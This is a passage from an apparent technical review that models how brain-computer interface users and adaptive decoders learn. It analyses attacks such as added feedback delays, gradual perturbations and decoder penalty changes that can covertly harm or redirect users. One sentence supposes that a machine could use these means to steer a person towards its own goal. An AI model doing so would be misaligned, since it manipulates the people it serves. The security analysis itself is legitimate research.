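A standard simplification is to model the person and the device together as a scaled integrator, a system whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, a study of arm movements, uses this model.

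*Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how delayed feedback can make a reaching movement overshoot. When the hand arrives at the target, the delayed feedback still shows it short, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand goes too far. The controller then pulls it back too far for the same reason. These swings die out if the controller responds gently or the delay is short, and grow otherwise.

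To find the boundary, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, $x=\cos\omega t$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$-\omega\sin\omega t=-k\cos(\omega t-\omega\tau)$$

The two sides match at every moment only if $\omega=k$ and $\omega\tau=\pi/2$, so the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late. The cursor settles only if

$$k\tau<\frac{\pi}{2}\approx1.57$$

With $k=6$ per second, the longest stable delay is about 0.26 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, $k\tau=1.2$, and the swings shrink by more than half each cycle. At 0.3 seconds, $k\tau=1.8$, and the swings grow by about 45 per cent each cycle, doubling roughly every two seconds. They would eventually stop growing, because the user's corrections are limited in strength and the screen has edges.

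In the unstable case, every velocity the decoder produces is exactly what the user asked for at that moment, so a static test would give it a perfect score. The harm comes entirely from the timing and requires no push on the cursor, whereas in the earlier example of late correction an attacker had to push it back and forth.

These delays are realistic. According to *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses*, sensory feedback takes about 50 to 300 milliseconds to reach the brain and be ready for use, which limits how strongly people can respond without losing stability. A user with $k=6$ and a delay of 0.2 seconds is about 62 milliseconds from the stability boundary. In *Investigation of Delayed Response during Real-Time Cursor Control Using Electroencephalography*, most participants were unsure whether there was a delay when it lasted 40 to 100 milliseconds. An added delay might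 therefore do harm before the user recognises it as a delay.

That comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because the equation describes someone who reacts only to what they see. Golub's monkeys predicted where the cursor was, and a user who does this can tolerate a longer delay. But the prediction depends on knowing the normal delay and how the decoder normally behaves, so an unexpected change in either would make it less accurate.

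Users can also become more cautious. If the user above lowers $k$ from 6 to 3, $k\tau$ falls to 0.9 and control is stable again despite the delay of 0.3 seconds. People with implants similarly modulate their neural activity less when the cursor's speed setting is high. A simulation with a fixed $k$ may therefore overstate the harm of a delay. However, lowering $k$ to adjust to a delay leaves the user more exposed to a push. The steady push of 20 mm/s produces an offset of 6.7 mm at $k=3$, compared with 3.3 mm at $k=6$.

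Willett's simulations show the same conflict under more realistic conditions. At a high speed setting, the cursor reached the target sooner but took longer to settle on it, and in one simulation with small targets it orbited the target instead of stopping. The best speed setting was lower for users with longer visual delays. Delay may also matter for speech interfaces. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that late or inconsistent feedback can disrupt the predictions speakers rely on.

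### Learning from one movement to the next

A simple model of learning tracks one number, the compensation $x_n$ that the user has built up by movement $n$. (The symbol no longer means the cursor's position error.) If the perturbation would shift an uncompensated movement by $p$, the remaining error is

$$e_n=p-x_n$$

and the user carries part of it into the next movement:

$$x_{n+1}=a\,x_n+b\,e_n$$

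The retention factor $a$ is the share of the compensation that carries over to the next movement, and the learning rate $b$ is the share of the error that the user learns from. The error should be measured early in the movement, before the user has had time to correct it.

Learning stops making progress when the amount the user forgets equals the amount gained from the error. Setting $x_{n+1}=x_n$ gives

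$$x_\infty=\frac{b}{1-a+b}\,p,\qquad e_\infty=\frac{1-a}{1-a+b}\,p$$

With $a=0.98$, $b=0.2$ and $p=10$ mm, the compensation settles at 9.09 mm and the error at 0.91 mm. The error stays above zero because the user forgets 2 per cent of the compensation after every movement and needs some error to relearn it.

When the perturbation stops, $p$ becomes zero but the compensation remains, so the after-effect starts at 9.09 mm. The table shows both changes, and negative errors are in the direction opposite to the perturbation.

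| Movements since the change | Error after the perturbation starts | Error after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 mm | −9.09 mm |
| 1 | 8.00 mm | −7.09 mm |
| 2 | 6.44 mm | −5.53 mm |
| 5 | 3.53 mm | −2.62 mm |
| 10 | 1.67 mm | −0.76 mm |
| 20 | 0.97 mm | −0.06 mm |

Both columns approach their final values at the same rate, because each movement multiplies the remaining gap by $a-b=0.78$. In this model, stopping an attack that the user has fully adapted to causes nearly as much error as starting it did.

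The size of the first error depends heavily on how abruptly the perturbation appears. If the perturbation grows to 10 mm in steps of 0.1 mm per movement instead of appearing at once, the error stays below 1.4 mm throughout. Suddenly removing the perturbation then leaves an after-effect of 8.7 mm.

A model can also combine correction and learning. Suppose the user facing the steady push of 20 mm/s learns to cancel about 91 per cent of it in advance. The remaining 1.8 mm/s produces an offset of only 0.3 mm, because the user still corrects errors within each movement. When the push stops, the user's learned compensation drives the cursor the other way at about 18 mm/s, and correction limits the offset to 3.0 mm. This after-effect is almost as large as the original offset of 3.3 mm. A model with learning but no correction would predict much larger values for both.

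### Experiments with a fixed decoder

The equation assumes that people and animals can learn to compensate and retain what they learn. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with a fixed decoder, where any lasting improvement must come from the user.

In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009), Ganguly and Carmena trained two monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They selected neurons they could record reliably for days (15 in one monkey and 10 in the other), fitted a linear decoder to each monkey's arm movements on the first day, and kept it fixed for up to 19 days. Both monkeys became faster and more accurate with practice. The monkey with 15 recorded neurons reached a stable level after day 8 and then performed accurately from the first few minutes of each session, so it was recalling the skill rather than relearning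 it each day.

As the monkeys learned, each neuron's preferred direction shifted at first and then settled. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of the 15 neurons showed no significant change. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary of the same title, asks how researchers should measure tuning in such experiments and what constrains it, but that dispute doesn't affect the monkeys' success rates. The same settling appeared in the first 200 milliseconds of each movement, when the monkeys had little time to react to the cursor, which supports treating learning separately from correction.

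The monkeys could even learn to use a decoder that did not describe arm movement. Ganguly and Carmena shuffled the weights of one monkey's 41-neuron decoder so that it could no longer predict the arm's position from recorded activity. From the third to the eighth day of practice, the monkey still got 94 per cent of trials right, so a decoder that scores poorly offline can still work well once the user has learned it.

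The skill was specific to the decoder, however. Performance dropped significantly when the experimenters swapped in a newly fitted decoder, although only some of the weights had changed, and it recovered quickly when they restored the old one. Such decoders can be equally good at predicting arm movements, so a change that looks harmless on recordings can still disrupt a user who has spent days learning the old weights. When the experimenters instead refitted the decoder every day, performance varied more and the neurons' tuning didn't settle during the experiment.

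One monkey also learned to use two decoders. After four days of practising with both, it got 97.5 per cent of trials right with the newer one and 99 per cent with the older one, and most of its neurons were tuned differently for each. The targets had different colours for the two decoders, so the monkey could tell which was in use. The single number $x_n$ cannot represent two skills held at once. A better model would keep a separate compensation for each situation the user can recognise. After-effects might then be small if the user can tell that a perturbation has ended, and larger otherwise.

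These experiments also show that the learning rate in the example may be far too high for some changes. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, which uses the same set-up, tracks improvement over 2,250 trials, in 15 stretches of 150. In the worked example, learning is almost complete after 20 movements. Cancelling one steady offset is much simpler than learning what a whole set of neurons does to a cursor, so $b$ has to match the perturbation and can't be treated as a fixed trait of the user.

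### Changes that users struggle to learn

*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) investigated why some changes are much harder to learn than others. The team recorded 85 to 91 channels of neural activity in two monkeys. The activity of many neurons tends to rise and fall together, and about ten shared patterns captured most of this coordination. The team called the space of these patterns the intrinsic manifold.

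Each day the monkeys began with a decoder that was easy to use, and the experimenters then changed it in one of two ways. After a within-manifold change, the familiar patterns of neural activity moved the cursor in new directions, so the monkey could regain control by using the same patterns differently. After an outside-manifold change, the monkey had to produce combinations of activity that its neurons did not normally produce to regain control.

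The team scored learning from 0, for no recovery in performance, to 1, for a full return to the earlier level. The monkeys learned significantly more in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes than in the 54 with outside-manifold changes, where performance mostly stayed poor for the whole session. When the team restored the easy decoder, performance briefly suffered after a within-manifold change but not after an outside-manifold one. The equation predicts this lack of an after-effect when the learning rate is near zero.

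Sadtler and colleagues checked that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first. They also found no significant difference in how far the mapping had turned or in how much individual neurons would have to alter their preferred directions. Measuring only the initial loss of control would therefore have made the two kinds look about equally harmful, although the monkeys largely overcame only one of them.

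A user such as T5 can cancel a constant push by trying to move the other way, which probably doesn't require unfamiliar patterns of neural activity. An attack that mixes up the contributions of different channels could be much harder to overcome.

The limit may be temporary. The experiments lasted hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might help with outside-manifold changes. Ganguly's monkey needed days to learn the shuffled decoder, which fits this suggestion, although nobody measured whether that decoder required patterns outside the monkey's manifold. It would be safest to simulate both a user who can't learn such a change and one who learns it slowly.

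Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show how to model this kind of limit by penalising neural activity that departs too far from its original pattern of correlations. They also found that people using a simulator that generated artificial neural signals could learn encoders matched to a fixed decoder. This extends the basic result to humans, but because the signals were artificial, it is weak evidence about which patterns a real brain could learn to produce.

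### What the linear model leaves out

The trial-by-trial equation has only one speed of learning. Sadtler and colleagues propose that within-manifold changes draw on fast adaptation and outside-manifold ones on slower skill learning. A common way to model several speeds is to split the compensation into a fast part and a slow part, both of which learn from the same error:

$$x_n=f_n+s_n,\qquad f_{n+1}=a_f f_n+b_f e_n,\qquad s_{n+1}=a_s s_n+b_s e_n$$

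Suppose the fast part has $a_f=0.6$ and $b_f=0.2$, and the slow part has $a_s=0.995$ and $b_s=0.02$. After long exposure to the 10 mm perturbation, the error settles at 1.8 mm, and the after-effect starts at 8.2 mm. Five movements later it is still 4.3 mm, against 2.6 mm in the one-speed model. It then takes nearly 40 more movements to halve, because the fast part now offsets a slow part that has barely begun to fade. A one-speed model fitted to a short experiment could badly underestimate how long an after-effect lasts.

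Deliberate strategy can shorten an after-effect. A user who works out that the cursor veers right may choose to aim left, and can stop as soon as the cursor behaves normally. Re-aiming could also produce a large improvement in a single movement, and fitting the equation to that improvement would wrongly give a very high learning rate. People and animals differ in how often they can re-aim. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, two monkeys used decoders that assigned each of four neural units to an arbitrary direction. The monkeys mostly changed the individual units' tuning or firing strength. Recordings of other neurons showed the shared rotation expected from re-aiming in only one of eight assignments. An attack that turns the whole cursor movement by a fixed angle would encourage re-aiming much more than these decoders did.

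Fatigue would probably alter several parameters at once. A tired user might be less willing to exert effort, which lowers $k$, and might also produce noisier signals and learn less from each error. Because the equations hold these parameters constant, they could be accurate for the first ten minutes of an attack but wrong after several hours.

The equations also leave out the possibility that the user gives up. Shanechi and colleagues first trained decoders without helping the monkey, and on three of eight days it gave up before gaining good control. The cursor had often become stuck at the edge of the screen. When the software helped steer the cursor early in training, the monkey always gained control eventually. This suggests that users can fail to learn if their first attempts are too frustrating.

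A simulation can include a rule for when the user quits. Suppose the user in the worked example abandons the device after three consecutive errors above 5 mm. The sudden perturbation causes errors of 10, 8 and 6.4 mm, so the user quits after the third movement and never reaches the final error of 0.91 mm. With the gradual perturbation, the error stays well below 5 mm, so the user continues, learns, and will show an after-effect when the perturbation is removed.

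Loss of trust may take longer to show and be harder to reverse. A user who no longer trusts the cursor might correct less, even after the attack ends. This lower $k$ would leave larger errors, which would seem to justify the distrust. None of these experiments measured trust, so any value for it in a simulation would be a guess.

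## Modelling a decoder that adapts alongside the user

The simulations so far pair the user model with a fixed decoder. In many interfaces, the decoder also learns, because it is recalibrated during use. Engineers write the decoder's update rule, so a simulation can copy it exactly, whereas the way the user learns has to be estimated. But the rule updates the decoder using data from a user who may also be changing.

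### Closed-loop decoder adaptation step by step

Closed-loop decoder adaptation refits the decoder to signals that the user produces while controlling the device. Madduri's muscle-signal interface is a good example because she describes every step. During a trial, her software repeats this cycle:

1. It records the signals $u_t$ on 64 channels for 20 seconds, along with the positions of the target, $s_t$, and the cursor, $\hat s_t$.
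2. It assumes that the user was always trying to move straight to the target, and labels each moment with the velocity $(s_t-\hat s_t)/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between cursor updates.
3. It finds the decoder $D^*$ that would have come closest to producing those velocities from the recorded signals.
4. It blends $D^*$ with the old decoder and starts again.

Step 3 minimises the cost

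$$\sum_t\Big\lVert D u_t-\frac{s_t-\hat s_t}{\Delta t}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda_D\lVert D\rVert_F^2$$

The last term adds up the squares of all the decoder's weights and multiplies the total by a penalty $\lambda_D$, which discourages large weights. Step 4 is a weighted average:

$$D_{\text{new}}=\alpha D_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)D^*$$

Madduri calls $\alpha$ the learning rate, although a larger $\alpha$ means slower adaptation. With $\alpha=0.75$ the decoder moves a quarter of the way to the new fit, and with $\alpha=0.25$ it moves three quarters of the way.

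Blending helps because a fit to 20 seconds of data is noisy. If the noise in successive refits were independent, the blended decoder would have about 14 per cent of the variance of a single refit at $\alpha=0.75$, and 60 per cent at $\alpha=0.25$. Slower blending also makes the decoder take longer to follow real drift.

Madduri and colleagues report in their review that closed-loop adaptation has kept brain interfaces working consistently for months, and that users can still form stable encoders while the decoder changes. But adaptation can't make up for signals that the user doesn't produce. The review cites a study of 168 first-time EEG users in which 22 per cent could not achieve efficient control even with an adaptive decoder.

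### When the inferred intention is wrong

The assumption in step 2 is often slightly wrong. Someone following a moving target may aim ahead of it, and someone close to the target may be braking. Even if the direction is right, the speed is a crude estimate, because the formula uses the velocity that would close the whole gap in one time step. The software is given the target's position in the laboratory, but in daily use it has to estimate that too, as T5's recalibration method did.

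To see what a wrong guess does, put the recorded signals in the columns of a matrix $U$ and the velocities that the user really intended in the columns of $V$. If the software infers $V+W$ instead, the refit gives

$$D^*=(V+W)\,U^{\top}\big(UU^{\top}+\lambda_D I\big)^{-1}$$

The errors $W$ enter the decoder through the product $WU^{\top}$. Random errors unrelated to the signals mostly cancel out over 1,200 samples, but errors that vary with the signals don't cancel, even in a longer recording.

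Suppose the old decoder was correct, but every inferred direction is 30 degrees clockwise of the true one. The refitted decoder then turns every movement 30 degrees clockwise. Blending it with the old decoder reduces the error to about 7 degrees at $\alpha=0.75$ and 23 degrees at $\alpha=0.25$. If the software makes the same mistake in five successive refits, those refits account for 76 per cent of the slowly adapting decoder ($\alpha=0.75$). The fast one ($\alpha=0.25$) reaches 75 per cent after one refit. When the inferences become correct again, the error fades at the same rate, so it outlasts the mistake.

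This calculation holds the user's signals constant, but a real user's corrections would change the data for the next refit. A model has to include both the user and the decoder as learners to predict where this process ends.

### Co-adaptation as joint control

Merel, Fox and colleagues, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, proposed such a model in 2013. They treat the user and the decoder as two controllers that share a task, which is to keep a cursor on a target moving through three-dimensional space. Leaving out the fact that electrodes pick up only some of the neurons, the model is

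$$u_t=A s_t+B\hat s_{t-1}+\text{noise},\qquad \hat s_t=F u_t+G\hat s_{t-1}$$

The user chooses $A$ and $B$, which determine how strongly the neural signals depend on the target and on the last visible cursor position. The software sets $F$ and $G$, which determine how strongly the cursor's position depends on the new signals and on its own previous position. Both objectives penalize tracking error, but the user's also penalizes strong neural activity. Without this penalty, the model's user could make the noise negligible by producing ever stronger signals.

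For a given user encoder, the best decoder is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a prediction. Optimal feedback control theory gives the user's best response to a given decoder. In the simplest simulation, the user and decoder took turns updating, each with access to the other's parameters. The error fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that depended somewhat on the user's initial encoder.

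In a more realistic version, the simulated user and the decoder each had to estimate the other's parameters from recent data. The team also tried a decoder that predicted how the user's encoder would change next and refitted itself to that prediction. This improved learning most when the simulated user expected the decoder to change a lot. Predicting more than one step ahead did no better, and sometimes did worse than ordinary co-adaptation.

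Merel and colleagues point out that if the process settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the user nor the decoder can gain by changing alone. There may be several such equilibria, some better than others. All these results come from simulations in which the software was given the user's true intention during training and the user learned almost ideally, so they are little guide to how long a person would take to learn.

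### Whether co-adaptation can beat a fixed decoder

In 2015, Merel and colleagues asked whether the decoder needs to adapt at all. Every co-adaptive session ends with the user's encoder paired with a decoder. If a computer can find the best possible pair in advance, engineers can install that decoder from the start and keep it fixed. A user who learns optimally will arrive at the matching encoder, and co-adaptation can't produce a better pair.

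The argument is sound, but it assumes that the designer knows what the user is trying to achieve (here, the smallest mean squared error), how noisy the signals are and which encoders the user can learn. It also assumes that the user eventually finds the best encoder, and it ignores how long this takes. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system would also need to track slow changes in the signals. With enough drift, the best decoder may perform poorly two months later.

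They tested this approach in the simulator experiment mentioned earlier, in which four people's arm movements drove six channels of artificial neural signals. In one set-up, the channel that responded to sideways hand movements was noisier than the one that responded to vertical movements, so the precomputed decoder required people to raise or lower a hand to move the cursor sideways. After a few minutes of exploration, people generally reached targets faster with the precomputed decoders than with decoders fitted to their natural movements. Both kinds of decoder stayed fixed during the test, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether co-adaptation could have done as well or better.

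Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, objects that the designer usually can't know the user's aims, and that a decoder in real use doesn't have access to the user's intention. He gives a condition under which co-adaptation beats a fixed decoder with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t+\ell M_T\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}<\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the user's loss at step $t$ with an adapting decoder, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the smallest loss the user could expect at that step with a fixed decoder. The remaining term is a safety margin. The constant $\ell$ limits how much one step can change the total loss, and $M_T$ is larger when earlier steps influence later ones more.

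For a speller that makes 1,000 selections, with each wrong letter counted as a loss of 1, the margin is about 86 errors if the selections are independent ($\ell=M_T=1$) and $\delta=0.05$. If the user would make at least 200 errors on average with the fixed decoder, co-adaptation satisfies the condition only if the user makes 114 errors or fewer with it. Selections in a co-adaptive system are unlikely to be independent, so the real margin would be larger.

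The condition is nearly circular, because checking it requires knowing how well the user would have done with the fixed decoder. Rabadi concedes that this is usually unknown but suggests estimating it from the user's learning rate.

Rabadi's result is compatible with that of Merel and colleagues because the two make different comparisons. Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best fixed decoder after the user has finished learning, while Rabadi compares it with any chosen fixed decoder and counts the errors made along the way. A fixed decoder that is ideal after months of practice could still lead to more errors than an adapting one over the first thousand letters. It might also be too difficult to learn directly. Madduri and colleagues' review cites evidence that gradual changes to the decoder can help people control interfaces that are hard to learn at first. Whether a particular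 user would do better with an adapting decoder is therefore an empirical question, and simulations of attacks should include both fixed and adapting decoders.

### Co-adaptation as a game

Since 2021, Madduri and her colleagues have treated co-adaptation as a game, meaning a situation in which each player's outcome depends on what the other does. The user controls an encoder $E$ and the software controls a decoder $D$. Each tries to reduce its own cost:

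$$c_E=\lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2+\lambda_E\lVert E\rVert^2,\qquad c_D=\lVert s-\hat s\rVert^2+\lambda_D\lVert D\rVert^2$$

The user's and the decoder's costs both include the same tracking error. The user's cost also includes a penalty for strong signals, which represents effort. The decoder's cost includes a penalty on its weights, which Madduri also calls "effort", though it serves mainly to keep the weights from growing without limit.

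With one channel, one dimension and a target at distance 1, the user produces the signal $E$ and the cursor goes to $DE$. At a stationary point, neither player can lower its cost by a small change. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$D(1-DE)=\lambda_E E,\qquad E(1-DE)=\lambda_D D$$

When both penalties equal $\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, there are three solutions: $E=D=\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, $E=D=-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, and $E=D=0$. In the negative solution, the user produces inverted signals and the decoder inverts them back. At zero, the user produces no signal and the decoder ignores its input. The zero solution is unstable, because a small change in the right direction moves the user and decoder towards one of the nonzero solutions.

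With unequal penalties, the equations give

$$1-DE=\sqrt{\lambda_E\lambda_D},\qquad \frac{D}{E}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_E}{\lambda_D}}$$

If both penalties are 0.1, then $D$ and $E$ are both about 0.95, and the cursor stops 10 per cent short of the target. Raising only $\lambda_D$ to 0.4 reduces $D$ to 0.63 and increases $E$ to 1.26, so the user works harder and the cursor stops 20 per cent short. Changing the software's penalty can therefore change the user's behaviour without changing the user's cost function.

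If both penalties are zero, any pair with $DE=1$ tracks the target perfectly. The decoder's weights could halve while the user's signals doubled without changing the cursor's behaviour, so tracking error alone would not reveal the shift.

The speed of learning also matters. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a step down the slope of its own cost, with step sizes $\eta_E$ and $\eta_D$. Madduri works out the case $\lambda=0.5$ and finds that the players settle if both step sizes are between 0 and 1. This case is unusually simple because, close to the solution, neither player's change affects the slope that the other one faces. Repeating the calculation for other values of $\lambda$ adds a second requirement:

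$$(1-\eta_E)(1-\eta_D)>(1-2\lambda)^2\,\eta_E\eta_D$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a decoder with a step size of 0.6 settles when the user's step size is 0.3, but not when it is 0.6. How fast a decoder can safely adapt therefore depends on how fast the user learns, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

The game assumes that learning rates are constant, that each channel adapts independently, and that the user knows which change in the encoder would lower the cost. It doesn't model how the user learns this. In the basic version, the user also doesn't correct errors during a movement.

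### The muscle-signal experiment

Madduri tested the game's predictions with the fourteen participants in the target-following experiment described earlier. She compared two blending rates ($\alpha=0.75$ and $0.25$), two decoder penalties ($\lambda_D=100$ and $1{,}000$) and two random starting decoders. Each participant tried all eight combinations in random order, took a break, then tried them all again.

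| What changed | Effect on tracking | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decoder adaptation | Less improvement during the trial | Estimated encoder changed less |
| Higher decoder penalty | No significant difference in improvement | Estimated effort rose, and the cursor moved more slowly |
| Different starting decoder | No significant difference in improvement | Slight differences in the final encoder and decoder |

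Tracking also improved from the first block to the second. The decoder restarted from the same random weights in each trial, so this improvement probably came from the participants. The encoder results are less certain, because Waggoner's objection to the estimation method applies to them.

Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a preprint on this work, conclude that the framework predicted the outcome of the interaction, but it predicted only the direction of the main effects, not their size. The higher penalty reduced the decoder's weights by much more than it increased the users' effort, so the cursor slowed down. Some users worked harder and kept roughly the same speed, some accepted a slower cursor, and others did a bit of both. A single effort penalty $\lambda_E$ for all users would miss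 these differences.

The settings also make the experiment a weaker test than it appears. In pilot sessions, Madduri had already found that the fastest of three blending rates harmed control, and she chose penalties that would not affect tracking error. The main experiment confirmed these two results in a larger group, but it was very unlikely to contradict them.

The fast decoder may have performed poorly because of noise rather than because the two learners disrupted each other. Madduri suggests that slow adaptation may be less sensitive to random fluctuations in the muscle signals, and the variance figures given earlier support this. Such fluctuations could make a fast decoder perform badly even if the user never learned anything. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the fast decoder more data for each refit, which would reduce the noise without changing $\alpha$.

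The penalty's effect on effort is more relevant to attacks, because users worked harder without any significant loss of tracking performance that could have revealed the change. Gillam reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and quotes Burden, one of its senior authors, who suggests a benign use: a rehabilitation device could draw out muscle activity that a patient finds hard to produce on command. Presumably a machine could use similar means to steer a person towards a goal of its own.

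### Two learners correcting the same error

The trial-by-trial model from the previous section needs only one more variable to show how the two learners share a correction. Let $d_n$ be the correction that the decoder has built up by movement $n$. The remaining error is now

$$e_n=p-x_n-d_n$$

and both learners respond to it:

$$x_{n+1}=a\,x_n+b\,e_n,\qquad d_{n+1}=d_n+c\,e_n$$

The decoder has its own learning rate, $c$, and doesn't forget. As before, let $a=0.98$, $b=0.2$ and $p=10$ mm, and let $c=0.05$. If each movement took four seconds, this learning rate would be close to Madduri's slow setting, in which the decoder moves a quarter of the way to a new fit every 20 seconds.

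| Movements since the perturbation began | Remaining error | User's compensation | Decoder's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 mm | 0.00 mm | 0.00 mm |
| 5 | 2.60 mm | 5.86 mm | 1.54 mm |
| 20 | 0.59 mm | 7.05 mm | 2.36 mm |
| 100 | 0.42 mm | 5.23 mm | 4.35 mm |
| 200 | 0.29 mm | 3.59 mm | 6.12 mm |
| 400 | 0.14 mm | 1.69 mm | 8.17 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.01 mm | 0.18 mm | 9.81 mm |

The user learns four times as fast as the decoder and makes most of the correction at first. The user's correction peaks at 7.1 mm after 14 movements, then gradually passes to the decoder until $d=10$ mm and $x=0$. The equations have a fast part, which shrinks by about 27 per cent with each movement, and a slow part, which takes about 184 movements to halve.

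The transfer happens because the user forgets. A small error remains while the user relearns what they have forgotten, and the decoder also learns from this error and keeps correcting until none is left. If the user forgot nothing ($a=1$), the error would disappear with the user supplying 8 mm and the decoder 2 mm, and that split would not change afterwards.

When a user's signals drift naturally, it helps if the decoder takes over a correction that the user would otherwise have to keep making. But the equations would work the same way if an attacker had caused the drift.

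If the perturbation stops after 20 movements, the next movement misses by 9.4 mm. If it stops after 1,000, the miss is almost 10 mm. These errors look nearly the same to the user but need different remedies. Restoring the original decoder after 20 movements would leave an error of 7.1 mm, because most of the compensation is in the user's habits. After 1,000 movements it would leave less than 0.2 mm, because nearly all of the compensation is now in the decoder. A different person using that adapted decoder would miss by 9.8 mm on the first attempt, despite never having experienced the perturbation.

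If nobody restores the decoder, the user again adapts first. The error falls to about 0.6 mm within 20 movements, but only because the user has learned to push about 7 mm against the decoder's outdated correction. The decoder then needs hundreds of movements to unlearn that correction. If an engineer pauses recalibration as a precaution, without restoring the old parameters, the decoder never unlearns it, so the user has to keep compensating and is left with a permanent error of about 0.9 mm.

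A faster decoder leaves the user less to learn. With $c=0.24$, roughly Madduri's fast setting, the user's compensation never exceeds 4.2 mm, and the slow part halves every 65 movements. This offers a simple explanation for why her participants' encoders changed less with the fast decoder. It doesn't explain why they tracked the target less well, because this model contains no noise.

Very fast adaptation can also overcorrect. With $c=1$, the decoder removes the entire error after the first movement, but the user has also learned to remove a fifth of it. The next movement therefore misses by 2 mm in the opposite direction.

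### When the two learners aim at different places

So far, the decoder has learned from the true error. Suppose instead that the software misplaces the user's target by 1 mm, so the decoder learns from $e_n+1$ (in millimetres), with no other perturbation. The decoder stops changing only when $e=-1$, with the cursor 1 mm off the real target. But the user sees this error and corrects for it, and the decoder responds to the correction as though it were another error to remove.

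The user and decoder reach a stalemate when the user compensates by 10 mm in one direction and the decoder by 11 mm in the other, leaving a visible error of only 1 mm. If the user's compensation disappeared, perhaps because somebody else took over the device, the cursor would miss by 11 mm. The better the user retains what they have learned, the worse the stalemate becomes. With $a=0.995$, the decoder's correction reaches 41 mm before it stops growing. A real user might notice the growing effort and give up long before that.

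A penalty on the decoder's correction limits this. If the decoder also loses 1 per cent of its correction after every movement, the same 1 mm mistake leads to a correction of 3.4 mm instead of 11 mm. However, the decoder then can't fully correct genuine drift. With the original 10 mm perturbation and a correct target, it would correct only 3.1 mm, and the user would have to correct 6.3 mm for as long as the drift lasted.

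## Fitting the user model and checking it against people

An engineer can read the decoder's learning rate from its code, but has to estimate the user's correction gain, learning rate and retention from recordings. If the decoder was also adapting during the recordings, those estimates can be badly wrong.

### How a fixed user can seem to learn

For every 20-second stretch in which the decoder stayed fixed, Madduri used linear regression to estimate the participant's encoder, the matrix that best predicted the 64 muscle signals from eight task variables. These were the target's position and velocity and the cursor's position and velocity errors, each in two dimensions. When she passed the predicted muscle signals through the decoder, the resulting cursor movements matched the real ones fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity. The estimated encoder changed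 less and less as a trial went on, and changed less overall in later trials. Madduri interprets this as users adapting and then settling.

The good fit shows that the encoder describes the signals within a stretch, but not why the encoder differs between stretches. Suppose a user corrects the full error up to a limit of 2 cm, the most they can manage. With a good decoder, the errors are about 1 cm to either side, and regression gives a gain of 1. With a poor decoder, the errors are 4 cm to either side, the corrections stay at 2 cm, and regression gives a gain of 0.5. The estimated gain doubles as the decoder improves, even though the user follows the same rule throughout.

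Slow fluctuations in the user's own signals can be even more misleading. A user might correct errors with a gain of 6 per second while their signals also contain a slight sideways pull that wanders as their posture changes. The cursor settles where the correction cancels the pull, so the user's total command is close to zero even though the error is not. A regression of commands on errors would then give a gain of about 0 instead of 6.

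### Waggoner's argument

Waggoner turned this concern into a formal argument about Madduri's experiment. In his notation, the estimated encoder for a stretch of data $W$ is

$$\hat E=\arg\min_E\sum_{s\in W}\lVert u_s-Ex_s\rVert^2$$

where $u_s$ is the user's signal and $x_s$ contains the task variables. He asks whether a given series of estimates could have come from only one series of user policies, and constructs two users to show that it could not.

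The first user never changes and always produces $u_s=E^\star x_s$. The second user's encoder is $E^\star+\Delta_s$, where the changes $\Delta_s$ cancel out over each stretch:

$$\sum_{s\in W}\Delta_s x_s x_s^{\top}=0$$

Regression can give the same estimate, $\hat E=E^\star$, for a user whose gain changes and a user whose gain is constant. For example, if a user's gain is 4 for the first ten seconds and 8 for the next ten, and the errors are equally large in both halves, the estimate is 6, the same as for a user with a constant gain of 6.

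Waggoner's theorem assumes that the decoder changes over time, that the next task state depends on the user, the decoder and some noise, and that each estimate uses a limited number of samples. If the user varies within a stretch, the user's changes can cancel out, as in this example. Regression can also miss them if the task variables are too closely related. For instance, if position error and velocity error always rise and fall together, regression can't tell which one the user is responding to.

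This proof is narrower than Waggoner's conclusion. It shows that a changing user can look fixed, but a fixed user who appears to change would be a more serious problem for Madduri's interpretation. Waggoner argues, without proving it, that this can happen because a changing decoder alters the states the user encounters. Different states alone aren't enough to create a false appearance of learning, which also requires something like the effort limit or the wandering pull. Regression will recover the right encoder whatever the decoder does if the user's rule is exactly linear, the noise is unrelated to the task variables, and those variables are sufficiently independent.

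Madduri's estimates became less accurate when she used 60 seconds of data instead of 20. The users may have been changing, but a fixed nonlinear rule could produce the same result as the decoder updates changed the size of the errors. Both explanations are plausible in real people.

Waggoner's argument does not undermine Madduri's results about the user and decoder as a joint system. Madduri tested the decoder settings in random order, so their effects on tracking error don't depend on the encoder estimates. The argument does weaken claims about what the users were trying to minimise or how fast they learned. Gillam describes the experiment as revealing how an interface can shape or nudge user behaviour, which is safer to read as a claim about the joint system. Average muscle activity would be stronger evidence than the size of an estimated encoder for the claim that users worked harder.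 Madduri and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

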